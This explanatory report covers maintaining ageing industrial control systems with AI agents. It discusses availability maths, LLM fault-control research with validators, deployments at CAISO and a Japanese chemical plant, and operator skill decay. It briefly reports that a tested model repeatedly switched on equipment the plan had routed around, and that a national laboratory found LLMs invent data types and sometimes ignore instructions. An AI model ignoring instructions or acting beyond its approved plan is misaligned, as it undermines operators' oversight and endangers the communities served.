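# Keeping legacy infrastructure maintainable when AI agents do the upkeep

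## Old control systems and the work that keeps them running

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Water works, substations, refineries and factories all run on it, and much of it is old. Keeping it running takes steady monitoring, diagnosis, tuning, repair planning, configuration changes and documentation. Utilities and industrial plants have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through tools, with limited supervision. An agent may well do the work better than the staff did, but it is less clear whether, after some years, the staff could still understand, repair and run the plant by themselves.

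### From the sensor to the operator's screen

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. For example, a pump might feed a town's water main at a steady 5 bar. A sensor on the pipe measures the pressure and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment by a fixed program. The PLC compares the reading with the target value, or setpoint, of 5 bar. If the reading is low, the PLC signals the motor drive to turn the pump faster. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that such loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, and that people may be unable to match this timing reliably.

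The loop runs without supervision, but operators can monitor and adjust it through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a system for watching and commanding equipment spread over many sites. A server in the control centre polls each site at a set interval (every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example), shows the readings on a screen and raises alarms. When an operator enters a new setpoint, the server sends it to the PLC. On an ordinary shift, an operator therefore seldom controls the pump directly and mostly changes the PLC's setpoint.

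A substation has different parts in the same arrangement. Instrument transformers measure current and voltage, and a protective relay opens a breaker when it detects a fault. The relay runs its own program locally and acts without a command from the control centre.

Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, a 1990s reference scheme named after Purdue University. The US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use its levels in their joint guidance on AI in OT. The examples below apply the levels to the two kinds of site.

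| Purdue level | Water works | Substation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pressure sensor, chlorine analyser, pump motor, valve | Instrument transformers, circuit breaker |
| 1: local controllers | PLC in the pump house | Protective relay, remote terminal unit |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | SCADA, operator screens |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historian (the database of past readings) | Historian, fault records |
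| 4 and 5: business networks | Work orders, purchasing, billing | Work orders, purchasing, investment planning |

An AI system's level affects what it can do. NIST advises utilities to set their firewalls to stop Level 4 devices from communicating directly with anything at Level 2 or below. Level 4 software that reads exported data can therefore recommend a new setpoint, but a person has to enter it. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, large language models typically run at that level, on business networks, while simpler predictive models run closer to the equipment.

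A safety instrumented system is separate from the normal controls and brings equipment to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset physical limit. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, so it keeps working if the ordinary controls fail. NIST describes it as typical of chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. A small water works may have only a pressure switch wired straight to the pump's starter. Some newer designs let the safety system and the control system exchange data, which is useful to operators but makes the two systems less separate. Both a full safety system and a simple pressure switch usually respond to trouble by stopping the process. This protects people and machinery from a bad command, whether from a person or from software, but does not maintain the water supply.

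### Why the equipment stays, and what makes it legacy

Pipes and pumps wear slowly, and a worn bearing is easy to replace, but control systems also become obsolete. Control Engineering's *How to overhaul control systems to keep the line and save money*, a trade article, gives the example of a conveyor whose frame and gearboxes stay in service for decades, through several generations of control system. NIST puts the usual life of office computing at three to five years and that of operational technology (OT) at 10 to 15, and adds that an OT system can last more than 20. Control Design's *Why you should upgrade your control system every 10 years*, another trade article, reports that some programmable logic controllers (PLCs) have run for over 40 years. The World Nuclear Association observes that nuclear plants are running for longer while their control components are becoming obsolete faster.

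Owners have sound reasons to leave old controls alone. Replacing them means stopping a process that customers depend on, and the owner must plan such an outage days or weeks ahead. Both vendor and user must also test the new software thoroughly before it is installed. Often only one vendor can support the system, and that vendor may withdraw support if the owner installs another company's software without approval, so the support terms are worth checking before connecting an AI agent. Usually, no single event forces the owner to decide. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on managing obsolescence and upgrading industrial automation and control systems (IACS)* (2021) describes signs that accumulate gradually, such as a notice that a part will go out of production or an operating system whose support ends in 2029, none of which requires action this year. The Energy Institute, a professional body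 for the energy industry, considers keeping an obsolete system a legitimate choice as long as someone plans for it.

Legacy equipment or software is still in service after its makers, documents or original engineers have become hard to reach, so age alone does not make a system legacy. Nuclear operators have had to think about this problem harder than most. *Management of ageing and obsolescence of nuclear instrumentation and control systems* (2022), guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how systems reach this state. A manufacturer may merge, go bankrupt or withdraw a product without consulting anyone, sometimes to push customers towards the next model.

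Software obsolescence is less visible, because a plant that has lost its source code can run well for years until somebody has to change a PLC's program. To do that safely, an engineer wants the original source files, with their comments, and the vendor's programming tools, which may need an operating system that nobody sells any more. The IAEA lists careless backups and the loss of those tools among the causes of software obsolescence.

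Parts run out more gradually. An owner can buy a last batch before production ends, then turn to resellers, who may sell counterfeits, and then strip components from retired equipment. Even a genuine spare card may expose an unknown incompatibility if the timing of the old digital circuits around it has drifted over many years.

Some modifications also go unrecorded. A contractor may change an alarm limit, or a repair shop may replace an obsolete component with a near equivalent, without anyone updating the drawings. Configuration errors or deficiencies contributed to about 25% of the events in the IAEA's Incident Reporting System. That figure is a share of reported events, not a rate, and it comes from the nuclear industry, which has far stricter rules on changes than a small water works. Basic controls on changes can help. In a dissertation on upgrading industrial automation, Ault included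 an audit of alarm settings in one upgrade and afterwards found no unauthorised changes. Alarms fell by 52% with the added controls in place.

The people who know how to maintain these systems also leave. The IAEA finds it "not uncommon" that support for a control system is good in its first years and declines until only a few individuals can still look after it. The Control Design article describes an old card that burns out when the power comes back on, in a plant where only one remaining person knows that the replacement needs firmware before it will work. This shortage of expertise predates AI agents, so a utility that brings in an agent because its last expert is about to retire is responding to a real problem.

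### One drifting sensor

The following invented example of a single fault shows what the upkeep tasks involve and how they relate to each other. The arithmetic is the same as for ordinary industrial sensors.

Over two months, the pressure sensor on the town's pump drifts until it reads 0.4 bar below the true pressure. The PLC, as programmed, speeds up the pump to keep the reading at 5 bar, so the operator's screen shows a steady 5.0 while the pipe is at 5.4. The control loop hides the sensor fault, and the eventual alarm is for high motor speed.

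Monitoring has now done its part, and diagnosis starts from an alarm that points at the wrong component. A burst main would also make the pump run faster, but then the flow would be up, and it is close to normal. A worn impeller would do it as well. To tell a worn impeller from a bad sensor, somebody needs a second measurement of the same pressure, so a technician walks to the pipe and reads a mechanical gauge: 5.4 bar. (CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend the same habit, checking against an independent sensor, for staff who have to judge whether an AI system's output is right.)

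The technician opens a work order, the record that authorises and tracks the job. To plan the repair, the technician has to find a replacement part and a morning when another pump can carry the load. The original sensor had a range of 0 to 10 bar and is no longer made. The stores have a newer one with a range of 0 to 16 bar.

That difference requires a configuration change. Both sensors report pressure as a current, from 4 milliamps at the bottom of the sensor's range to 20 at the top. At 5 bar the old one sent 12 milliamps and the new one sends 9. A PLC still set for the old range would convert 9 milliamps to 3.1 bar and keep speeding up the pump until the current reached 12 milliamps. By then the pressure would be 8 bar in a main meant for 5. The technician therefore changes the scaling in the PLC and checks it on the SCADA screen. The technician then tunes the pump control, because the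 new sensor responds faster and the pump has started to hunt, speeding up and slowing down around the setpoint.

Documentation comes last, when people want to go home. The technician corrects the instrument list and the drawing, saves a copy of the altered program, notes the cause of the fault and closes the work order. If the technician skips this step, the plant has one more undocumented modification. Years later, someone unaware of the change may fit an old 0-to-10 sensor from the shelf, and the town's pressure will drop to 3.1 bar while the screen shows 5.

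An agent with access to the readings, manuals and work-order system could in principle do most of this work, apart from visiting the pipe. The technician would then fit the part without having worked out what was wrong.

### What repair time does to availability

Maintainability is how readily people can restore a system to working order with the skills, records, parts and tools they have. *Maintainability*, a reference entry from the engineering association IEEE, treats it more narrowly, as a design attribute that can't be added after manufacture. But the entry also assumes that maintenance is done by "personnel with defined skill levels", using prescribed procedures and resources. If the staff lack those skills, repairs take longer even though the design hasn't changed.

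The effect on service follows from a standard formula, which IEEE gives as

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where A is availability, the fraction of time the system is fit for use, MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR the mean time to repair. The figures below are illustrative. A system fails every 1,000 hours and staff repair it in 4. An agent then halves the number of failures. In one version the staff still manage a repair in 4 hours; in the other they no longer know the equipment and need 40.

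| Case | MTBF (hours) | MTTR (hours) | Availability | Hours down per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1,000 | 4 | 99.6% | 35 |
| Agent, staff still practised | 2,000 | 4 | 99.8% | 17 |
| Agent, staff out of practice | 2,000 | 40 | 98.0% | 172 |

The middle row is a good case for agents. In the bottom row, the plant has half as many failures as it had at the start but nearly five times the downtime. Availability depends only on the ratio of MTBF to MTTR, which a US Army reliability manual, *TM 5-698-1*, illustrates by plotting different pairs of values that yield the same availability. Halving the failures offsets at most a doubling of repair time, to 8 hours. To make up for 40-hour repairs, the agent would have to prevent nine failures in ten.

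The bottom row is also a pessimistic case for agents, because in it the agent never helps with a repair. If repairs instead take 4 hours with the agent's help and 40 without it, the average stays below 8 hours, and the plant remains better off than before, as long as the agent is unavailable for fewer than one repair in nine. A dependable agent might easily meet that condition. The danger is that a power cut or a network intrusion can disable the agent and the plant at the same time.

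The 40 hours is an assumption, and what it includes depends on the definition. NASA's *Availability* uses the strict definition of MTTR, which excludes administrative delay and time spent waiting for parts. Operational availability is a broader measure that includes both, and only it would count a day spent waiting for an outside specialist. The Energy Institute points out that a repair can be slow because spare parts are out of stock or equally because staff lack skill and knowledge, so a utility that tracks its repair times has an early sign of both problems. Averages also hide the length of each outage, which matters because a town with a day's water in its reservoir will still have water during a 4-hour repair but will run out during a 40-hour one.

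A utility needs skilled staff, knowledge of its plant and complete records to keep repairs short, and a fallback to keep supplying customers during them. Staff need to be practised at tasks such as tracing a fault with a meter or starting a pump by hand, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause them to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Some knowledge of the plant has never been written down, and the IAEA advises nuclear operators to pass it on through mentoring and a formal handover whenever a system changes hands. Records now have to cover the agent's changes as well as everyone else's, and CISA and the ACSC ask that logs show AI decisions under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. The fallback is to run the plant without the agent, either on conventional automation or by hand. The two agencies want such a failsafe for every process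 that uses AI, and manual operation requires someone on shift who can still do it.

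## What AI agents do in utilities and plants today

Most of the agents that utilities and plants are now trying out use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. An LLM only reads and writes text, so it cannot by itself read a pressure sensor or move a valve. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, describes the software needed to connect an LLM to a plant. One program describes the plant's current state in text and adds a task and standing instructions. Another converts the model's answer into a command or data record that ordinary software can use. The connection to the equipment often runs through a digital twin, a software copy of the plant that tracks its readings and can simulate what would happen next.

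### From a fault to a command

Researchers at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg have published a detailed design for such an agent. It is for fault-tolerant control, which means keeping a process running safely after part of it has failed. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built and tested the system, and *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) explains how to adapt it to other plants.

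The loop starts with a conventional monitoring program that doesn't use an LLM. The program compares readings, setpoints and valve positions with their normal ranges and reports a fault when one falls too far outside its range.

The LLM then needs information about what the fault means in this particular plant. That information is in piping diagrams, operating limits, maintenance records and lists of interlocks, the fixed rules that block unsafe combinations such as running a pump against a closed valve. Searching these documents one at a time tends to miss the relations between them. The researchers therefore store the contents as a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which tank a valve feeds and what that tank's maximum level is. A query retrieves the facts connected to the fault and adds them to the LLM's prompt.

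In one call, the LLM picks an operating state the plant can safely move to, such as pumping through the bypass. In another, it turns that choice into commands, such as opening a particular valve to 30%. The digital twin simulates the commands, and a validator, which is mostly fixed rules, checks the result for broken interlocks, exceeded limits, a slow recovery or a valve that would have to move faster than it can. If the proposal fails, the LLM gets the reason and tries again.

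The tutorial writes the loop as three expressions (slightly simplified here):

p = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)

a ~ π(· | p)

z = V(x, a, K, M)

Here x is the state of the plant, f the detected fault and K the knowledge graph. R retrieves the relevant part of K, h contains the reasons for earlier rejections, and Φ combines everything into a prompt, p. The LLM is π, and a is the action it proposes. The sign ~ means that a is drawn at random, so the same prompt can produce different proposals. The validator V tests the proposal against a model of the plant, M, and returns a verdict, z. Only accepted actions reach the equipment. After a fixed number of rejections, a conventional safety routine takes over.

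Because the LLM's output varies, the system's safety depends on the validator, V, which the tutorial describes two ways to build. A symbolic validator checks a proposal against a list of what exists and what the plant's logic allows. It takes very little computation and catches an invented valve or a forbidden step, but it doesn't model physics, so it would pass a temperature setpoint that the cooling system can't reach. A simulating validator would catch that error because it copies the plant's state into the digital twin and runs the process forward. The simulation takes much longer, so the LLM gets fewer attempts.

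Both kinds are only as reliable as the information they start from. A simulation that took its starting pressure from the drifting sensor described earlier would approve commands based on a pressure of 5.0 bar when the real pressure was 5.4 bar. Vyas and colleagues also point out that a digital twin can check an action only against faults that somebody has already modelled.

The tutorial specifies that the LLM never holds "execution authority". This is true of the LLM but could mislead a plant manager, because the validator that approves its proposals is also software, and no person has to act between the alarm and the command. The system logs every proposal with the facts behind it, the verdict and the outcome, and people can use that record afterwards.

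AI agents do little of the diagnosis. Vyas and colleagues left locating faults to the monitoring program because they judged that it takes broader evidence and more open-ended reasoning. The LLM started work only after it received a diagnosis. With the drifting sensor, diagnosis was most of the work and required a technician with a mechanical gauge.

### Success rates and response times

Vyas and colleagues tested the loop on two simulated processes with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Both models were much less capable than the best available by 2026, so the failures are better evidence of the limits of small, cheap models than of LLMs in general.

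The first process was a mixing module with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. The researchers injected five faults, including a leak, a clogged pipe and a failing pump, and ran each ten times. They report success in 60 of 60 runs for GPT-4.1-mini and 51 of 60 for GPT-4o-mini, with mean times of 33 and 41 seconds. Those totals appear to include ten fault-free runs, without which the scores are 50 of 50 and 41 of 50.

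GPT-4o-mini's errors were using equipment the plan didn't need and taking unnecessary detours. It never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed. When the main pump had degraded, the model repeatedly switched it on even though the plan had already routed around it, and half of those runs failed. When a sensor was faulty, the model sometimes chose the bypass while the normal route still worked. Telling the model what was wrong with its proposal fixed fewer than half of the runs that needed correction in these two scenarios, but all of them in the other scenarios.

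The second process was a stirred-tank reactor, a vessel with a cooling jacket that carries off the heat of the reaction. The agent had to choose new setpoints for temperature, level and feed. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, taking 52 seconds on average, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 23, taking 43 seconds. In one fault, deposits on the cooling surface slowly reduced the flow of heat out of the reactor, and the temperature kept rising even with the cooling valve fully open. The agent reduced the feed, which lowered both heat and output, much as an experienced operator might have done. GPT-4o-mini did worst when a cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, succeeding in 4 of 10 runs. The researchers counted a run as failed whenever the conventional routine had to take over, so a failure does not mean the reactor became unsafe.

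Real equipment is harder to control than a simulation, even on a laboratory bench. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which an LLM had to hold the average temperature of two small heaters steady while a fan blew on one of them. The LLM took an average of 34 seconds to respond with the real heaters and 12 in simulation. The real heaters kept warming while it worked, so its readings were out of date by the time it answered, and it made more corrections as a result. The experiment also tested a PID controller, the standard feedback formula in industrial control, which needs no AI. The LLM's average error was about a third larger than the PID controller's on the real heaters and about three times as large in simulation.

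A half-minute delay from an LLM is acceptable when changing a setpoint on a slow process, but too long for a loop that has to correct a pump's speed several times a second. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues leave such loops to conventional controllers. They also advise against using an LLM where a simple rule base already covers the faults.

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) simulated a Siemens-style demonstration line in which six stations around a conveyor put wooden blocks on a plate. They gave agents nine production tasks, ten times each, and compared three ways of organising them: a coordinator directing specialist agents, specialists messaging each other, and one agent running everything. All three completed the five simplest tasks every time. The last three tasks, the most relevant to old equipment, contained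 hidden faults that raised no alarm.

| Hidden fault | Coordinator | Messaging specialists | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One station holds only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Station reports success but places no block | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Belt reports success but the plate stays put | 100% | 50% | 40% |

Solve rates across all nine tasks were 87%, 93% and 93%, and mean times ranged from 163 to 353 seconds. Nobody had programmed a response to the hidden faults, so the successes are evidence that an LLM can notice when a machine's report doesn't match the physical result. In most runs with the defective blocks, the coordinator sent the work back and forth between assembly and inspection for about 17 minutes, until the run timed out. No arrangement did well on all three faults, and an owner can't know in advance which kind will occur.

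Köhle and colleagues ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4, on a single workstation, which matters to a utility that wants to keep plant data on site and make repairs without relying on an internet connection. But their factory was simulated, as were both processes in the fault-tolerant control study.

### How much authority deployed systems have

In working plants, systems differ most in what they may do without a person. The pump from the earlier example shows the range.

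| Authority | What the system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Finds the pump's manual and past faults | Works out what to do |
| Advises | Recommends a new setpoint | Decides, and enters it |
| Acts on approval | Prepares the change and sends it once approved | Approves or rejects each change |
| Acts within limits | Changes the setpoint between 4.8 and 5.2 bar | Watches, and can switch it off |

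The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, uses AI agents that inform and advise. Owners of power stations and lines must ask CAISO before they take equipment out of service for maintenance, and its staff check whether the grid can run without it. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. The volume is high because CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Analysts spend around 40 hours in total reviewing each day of outages.

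CAISO and the software company OATI developed the agents slowly. Latitude Media reported in 2025 that OATI first met more than 200 CAISO staff to trace how they worked. Operators then tested four agents one at a time to find errors in each task before combining the agents. One agent scans a request's free-text notes for operational keywords and flags discrepancies. Another compares the request with similar past outages. The system can also pick out the three relevant procedures from hundreds of documents, and the relevant paragraphs within them.

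According to Khuhro, the agents are now in production. Each night they analyse more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. They check the modelling and the effect on the market, compare each request with the historical record, and write a report that is ready when reviewers start work. A separate agent watches critical outages and raises an alert if conditions change. Reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the decision.

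Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, and the figures come from OATI's account of a conference panel at which a CAISO adviser spoke. In CAISO's own *ISO 2025 Year in Review*, its chief executive, Mainzer (2025), called the system a pilot for planned maintenance requests and gave no performance figures. In a report to its board that December, CAISO (2025) likewise described a pilot to "help manage" planned outages. The claim that the system moved from pilot to production in 2026 therefore relies on the vendor's account, though the vendor gave that account alongside its customer.

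The eight minutes of computer time covers only a first pass, so it can't be compared directly with the 40 hours of people's time for the whole review. According to Latitude Media, CAISO planned to measure whether total review time fell, and first had to establish how long a review took. Khuhro gives the 40-hour figure but doesn't say how long reviewers take now.

### A controller that runs part of a chemical plant

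At a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, AI has much more authority but a much narrower job. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene there by distilling it from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons. Conventional controls could not keep the liquid level steady in one distillation column while making the most of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Since 2022, an AI controller from Yokogawa, an automation company, has adjusted the valves instead.

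This controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions on a simulator, a formula scores the results, and the program gradually settles on actions that score well. It reads measurements from the column and sets the positions of two valves. Unlike a language-model agent, it doesn't search manuals, plan repairs or explain itself in words. It is relevant to agents because it provides a rare long record of AI directly controlling a plant, and because of how ENEOS came to give it that control.

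Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that engineers trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data, and went back to training whenever they could not explain its behaviour. The controller then spent six months in advisory mode, recommending valve positions while operators decided whether to enter them. ENEOS connected it to the valves only after those six months, within fixed limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still active.

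The first test of direct control ran for 35 days in January and February 2022. No operator had to take over and no product fell below specification. Yokogawa (2023) reported that over about a year, as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, the controller used 40% less steam than manual control had. By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years. All these figures come from Yokogawa, its customer or coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. The 40% reduction is relative to people adjusting valves at intervals, not to another automatic system.

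In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff now say they are comfortable with it and have learned from watching it.

The controller also needs upkeep. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. But it later reported that a new, more stable version started up after that shutdown and that plant staff were still refining it. The column's maintainers now have to understand a trained model as well as two valves.

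Operators can switch the AI off and return to the ordinary control system at any time. But on this column, the ordinary system needed a person to work the valves every 15 minutes. The column has now run automatically for four years, so a newer operator may never have done that job for a full shift.

### Products, prototypes and the work that remains with people

For water works, power stations and PLC programming, vendors' announcements and research prototypes are easier to find than results from a named plant. Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges*, an October 2026 article supplied by the software vendor Xylem Vue, says that agents are "beginning to deliver" value in resilience, auditing and preserving knowledge. This vendor's view of its own market is weaker evidence than California's, where the customer itself has at least described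 the project.

Power-grid laboratories are working on more ambitious tools. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, includes a generative-AI tool that adds priorities and action times to SCADA alarms. The slides present a fully automated combination of a digital twin and a language model as a planned next step. According to Khuhro, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has designed agents that test their own recommendations by calling conventional power-flow software. These tests serve the same purpose as the validator described earlier, since the laboratory found that LLMs make up types of data and sometimes ignore instructions.

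LLMs seem well suited to writing PLC programs, since a program is text and software can test it before it reaches a machine. Vyas and Mercangöz describe LLM4PLC, a 2024 research system that turns plain-language descriptions into PLC code and uses a checking program to correct it. Köhle and colleagues suggest something similar as an alternative to agents that run machines live. The agent would work out a production sequence in simulation, and an engineer would review the finished program before anyone installs it. This has a clear advantage for an old plant, because the approved program runs the same way every time and keeps running if the agent is unavailable.

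So far, agents have taken over some of the desk work of upkeep and little else. In California, they search procedures, write reports and do the first review of maintenance requests, but people still make the decisions. As recently as February 2026, DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), a conference announcement for an OATI-sponsored session, described the grid AI then ready for sale as mostly customer chatbots and forecasting. The system with direct control at Yokkaichi is a specialised controller that replaced one manual task. LLMs have found the causes of faults and corrected them in simulation. None of these projects has yet replaced the technician who reads the gauge, fits the new sensor and changes the scaling in the PLC.

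### The case for using agents

Owners have good reasons to extend their use of agents, because experienced staff are leaving. The American Water Works Association estimates that more than 30% of US water professionals will retire by 2030, according to Water Online. ENEOS cited the retirement of experienced staff as one of the pressures behind its own project. If nobody applies for a job, the alternative to an agent may be a vacancy rather than a skilled operator.

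Alarms are another reason to use agents. A single failure can set off an alarm flood, a long series of alarms that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Software can sort hundreds of these messages and compare them with the plant's diagrams while the operator deals with the most urgent one. This work also requires little authority because the agent doesn't operate any equipment, although ranking alarms badly wastes the operator's attention, which can be serious.

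Rare faults are, in principle, a stronger argument for using agents. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that an operator may meet a particular failure once in a career and then have to act under pressure, often from memory. Vyas and colleagues add that expertise varies from shift to shift, whereas an agent has the same documents available at any hour. But the evidence for agents is weakest on rare faults. Researchers had modelled most of the tested faults in advance, and agents had mixed results with hidden faults in the simulated factory. If nobody has foreseen a fault, there is also no simulation of it to check the agent's answer.

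Grid operators' work is also becoming more complex, because they now have to manage thousands of solar, wind and battery sites and very large new customers such as data centres. At the panel that Khuhro describes, Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute said that operators have more data and more scenarios to weigh, often with less experience of unfamiliar conditions. A few people already can't carefully review 700 outage requests a day.

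ENEOS chose to keep conventional control on the loops it handled well, and looked for a task for AI that had a clear objective, useful data and frequent manual work. Vyas and Mercangöz expect LLM agents to advise on non-critical matters before anyone trusts them with direct control.

Vyas and colleagues consider the knowledge graph the largest cost of deploying their system, because somebody has to collect and organize each plant's diagrams, interlock lists and limits. Software can extract some of this automatically, but a person still has to review whatever affects safety. The paper treats this work as a one-time cost, but at a legacy site with unrecorded modifications, it is likely to cost more and to need repeating. The reviewer also has to know the plant well enough to spot errors. If a utility brings in an agent only after its last expert retires, it will have lost the person best able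 to check the information the agent is given.

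## How operators lose skills they no longer use

Concern about operators losing their skills long predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on research with process operators and airline pilots to argue that automating an industrial process may worsen the problems with its human operators rather than solve them. Researchers have since measured some aspects of skill loss, though mostly in occupations other than plant operation.

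### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable will automate as many of their tasks as possible. Operators keep the tasks nobody could automate, which often include taking over when something goes wrong. They used to get practice from the tasks that are now automated, so they are less prepared for the hardest part of the job than when they did all of it.

Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, above all the fine judgement of how far to move a control and when. Suppose somebody has to raise the pressure in the town's main from 5 bar to 5.5 by hand. An experienced operator makes a few changes to the pump's speed and the pressure settles, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots the other way. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may control the pump like a beginner. If the pressure then swings, the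 operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large.

Diagnosis depends on knowing how the process behaves. The less people use this knowledge, the harder it is to recall. They acquire it by trying things and seeing the results, so they retain little from a classroom course without practical exercises. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has to act without that preparation.

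The loss can take a generation to show. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Upkeep by agents could come to depend on former manual workers in the same way. In a two-year trial, most of the agent's supervisors will have done the work themselves, so a successful trial is weak evidence of how their successors would manage.

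Keeping the agent in advisory mode may not preserve these skills either. According to Bainbridge, operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice at working them out. An operator can enter a recommended setpoint without thinking about why the pressure was wrong.

Operators may also resent the change. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge describes pure monitoring as a very boring job that carries a lot of responsibility but gives operators no chance to acquire or keep the abilities it requires.

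Bainbridge did not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly, and made an exception for operators who face frequent alarms, since they get plenty of experience in their normal work. Skill loss therefore depends largely on how much of the work an agent leaves to people.

### How much practice an agent leaves

In a hypothetical plant, 20 operators equally share 40 manual interventions a year, such as restarting a tripped pump or holding a tank level by hand, so each operator does two a year. If an agent handles 95% of the interventions, two a year remain for the whole plant, and each operator does one every ten years.

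| Share the agent handles | Left to people each year | Per operator each year | Average gap for one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2 | 6 months |
| 50% | 20 | 1 | 1 year |
| 80% | 8 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| 95% | 2 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.02 | 50 years |

The gap grows fastest over the last few percentage points. Improving the agent from 80% to 95% lengthens it by seven and a half years, while going from 0% to 50% adds only six months. An owner who extends an agent's duties in small steps may therefore see little change in the staff's skills for a long time, then a large drop.

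The time between interventions also varies around its average. If interventions occur at random, an operator who averages two a year has about a one-in-seven chance of going a whole year without any. An operator who averages one every ten years has about a 90% chance of going a year without any, and about a 60% chance of going five years without any. Many of these operators would face their first real intervention several years after training.

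The remaining cases are also likely to be harder. Suppose that 36 of the 40 interventions were routine and four were difficult, and that the agent takes over all the routine ones and two of the difficult ones. Operators used to handle nine routine interventions for every difficult one, but now they handle only difficult ones and have no routine ones to learn from.

The change at Yokkaichi was larger than in this example. Operators there used to adjust the column's valves about 32 times in an eight-hour shift, and in normal running they no longer do so at all. This is not necessarily bad, because when an agent handles an intervention correctly, a tired operator can't get it wrong. The arithmetic also leaves out other practice, such as starting a pump by hand after maintenance. Whether a gap of ten years does any harm depends on how fast the skills fade.

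### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists have studied skill loss for more than a century, mostly by training people, leaving them alone for a while and testing them again. To compare results from different tasks, they express the change as a standardised difference:

d = (average score at the later test − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1 means that the average person now scores lower than about five in six people did at the end of training.

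*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results on skill decay from 53 articles. According to *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the 1998 analysis found almost no loss within a day of training (d = −0.01) and a very large loss after more than a year without use (d = −1.40). A loss that large would put the average person in about the bottom tenth of the newly trained group. But half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2%, about four results, came from gaps of more than a year. The estimate for the longest gaps, which matter most to a plant with a reliable agent, is therefore based on very little data.

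Tatel's own analysis is much larger, with 1,352 results from 457 sources, including many recent medical studies with gaps of months or years. It covers only skills that involve movement, such as typing, giving CPR or inserting a breathing tube. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), gives these average rates:

| What the test scored | Further loss per month without use | Time to lose half of what training gained |
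|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 standard deviations | 6.5 months |
| Speed | 0.06 | 13 months |
| Both together | 0.06 | 11 months |

Even without an agent, the operators in the example wait six months on average between interventions, which is about the time it takes to lose half of the accuracy gained from training. With the agent, the average wait is 18 times that half-life. If these averages applied directly, almost none of the gain from an operator's original training would remain by the time it was needed.

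The rates of skill loss measured in such studies probably don't apply so directly to plant operators. Most participants had only just learned the skill, while many operators have used theirs for decades. Tatel also found that people retained real-world tasks better than laboratory ones, and complex tasks better than simple ones, at least on some measures, and running a plant is both real and complex. The rates may predict skill loss better for a recent recruit than for a veteran.

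The true loss may also be greater, because tests of retention often allow several attempts, and people relearn quickly enough that the later attempts raise the score. In 378 of Tatel's results, performance was better at the later test than at the end of training, which is hard to explain by retention alone. Fast relearning doesn't help an operator much if the first wrong move trips a pump, though it does help one who has an hour to regain control of a slow process.

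*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, an analysis of 111 results from research relevant to workplace training, found a weaker pattern. The average loss was 0.38 standard deviations. For gaps of a day or more, the loss ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear straight-line relationship to the length of the gap. A utility therefore shouldn't treat six and a half months as an expiry date for skills.

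### Hand skills, diagnosis and remembered procedures

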